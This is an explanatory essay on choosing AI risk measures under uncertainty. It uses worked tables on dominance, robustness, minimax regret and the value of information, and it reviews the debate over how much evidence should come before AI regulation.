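Suppose measure A is estimated to remove 10–40% of a risk, B 20–30%, and C 1–5%. C ranks last because even the lowest estimates for A and B are above its highest, which decision theorists call dominance. But A and B can't be ranked on this evidence, because either could be better and both ranges have a midpoint of 25%.

An official could still choose between partial measures by comparing how they perform in different scenarios. Suppose measure A is a set of safeguards on AI models, B is DNA order screening, and C is a register of developers.

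| Scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models stay closed | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Some capable models are open | 25% | 25% | 3% |
| Most capable models are open | 10% | 30% | 1% |

B is more robust than A because it removes at least 20% of the risk in every scenario. An official who wants to avoid a very poor result should choose B, while one who is confident that models will stay closed should choose A. Another common rule, minimising the worst possible regret, doesn't favour either, because either choice could turn out 20 points worse than the other.

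Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied a similar approach to the capabilities, meaning powers and resources, that a government might need in an AI crisis (*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). They chose scenarios that differ as much as possible, for example in whether the harm is intended, and rated each capability coarsely in each scenario. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. The ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so governments that disagree about how cautious to be could still agree to start with those. When they counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis, the ability to contain a deployed AI system ranked first instead.

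Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The method also gives every scenario equal weight, so the ranking depends on which scenarios are in the collection. As a warning, they cite American emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

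More research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. For example, measure A might remove either 10% or 40% of a risk, and measure B either 20% or 30%. Each measure's two figures are equally likely, the two effects are independent, and the government can adopt only one measure. Without further research, either choice removes 25% of the risk on average.

| Study that reveals | Choice after the study | Average reduction | Gain |
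|---|---|---|---|
| A's true effect | A if it removes 40%, otherwise B | 32.5% | 7.5 points |
| B's true effect | B if it removes 30%, otherwise A | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| C's true effect | A or B, as before | 25% | None |

If each point is worth $10 million, the government should pay up to $75 million to learn A's effect for certain and nothing to learn C's. Real studies are less reliable, and a study of A that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth $45 million. Evidence is enough for a decision once no affordable study could be expected to improve the decision. A government choosing between B and C already has enough evidence, however uncertain the two figures are.

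### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Some politicians, investors and researchers want strong evidence of a risk before governments regulate it, and Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are no past data for checking estimates of the risk from AGI. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position, wanting a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

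These concerns matter because a rule based on a mistaken forecast can burden useful products for years. Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it happens. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. These examples show that people can abuse the argument, but they only include cases in which the sceptics were wrong, so they don't show how often early warnings turn out to be right.

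Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would produce evidence, most of them duties to document something. Bommasani and colleagues also want a registry, testing and incident reporting, so the two sides are closer here than they first seem. Casper and colleagues complain, however, that Bommasani and colleagues give regulators no particular role in these measures. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such measures should be compulsory.

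Casper and colleagues claim that a register would be cheap, but not every goal on their list is. Independent risk assessments can be expensive, and some safety tests in 2026 harmed outside companies. A duty that is expensive or risks harm needs more evidence to support it than a cheap, harmless one, even if its purpose is to collect evidence.

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because it delays whatever good a measure would do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the technology changes so quickly that there is no stable scientific consensus, so a government that waits for one may wait a long time. If the government choosing between A and B is planning for ten years and waits one year for a perfect study of A, it has nine years left to use the measure it chooses.

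| Plan | Average reduction over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt A or B now and never reconsider | 25% |
| Adopt nothing for a year, then choose | 29.25% |
| Adopt B now, then keep it or switch to A | 31.75% |

If the government can switch measures without losing any risk reduction, acting first and reconsidering later gives the best result. There is a 50% chance that it will want to switch, so waiting is better only if replacing B would lose more than five points of risk reduction. The case for gathering more evidence first is therefore strongest for rules that are hard to undo. It is weakest when the study depends on data that companies will share only if a rule requires it, because a government that waits won't get the study.
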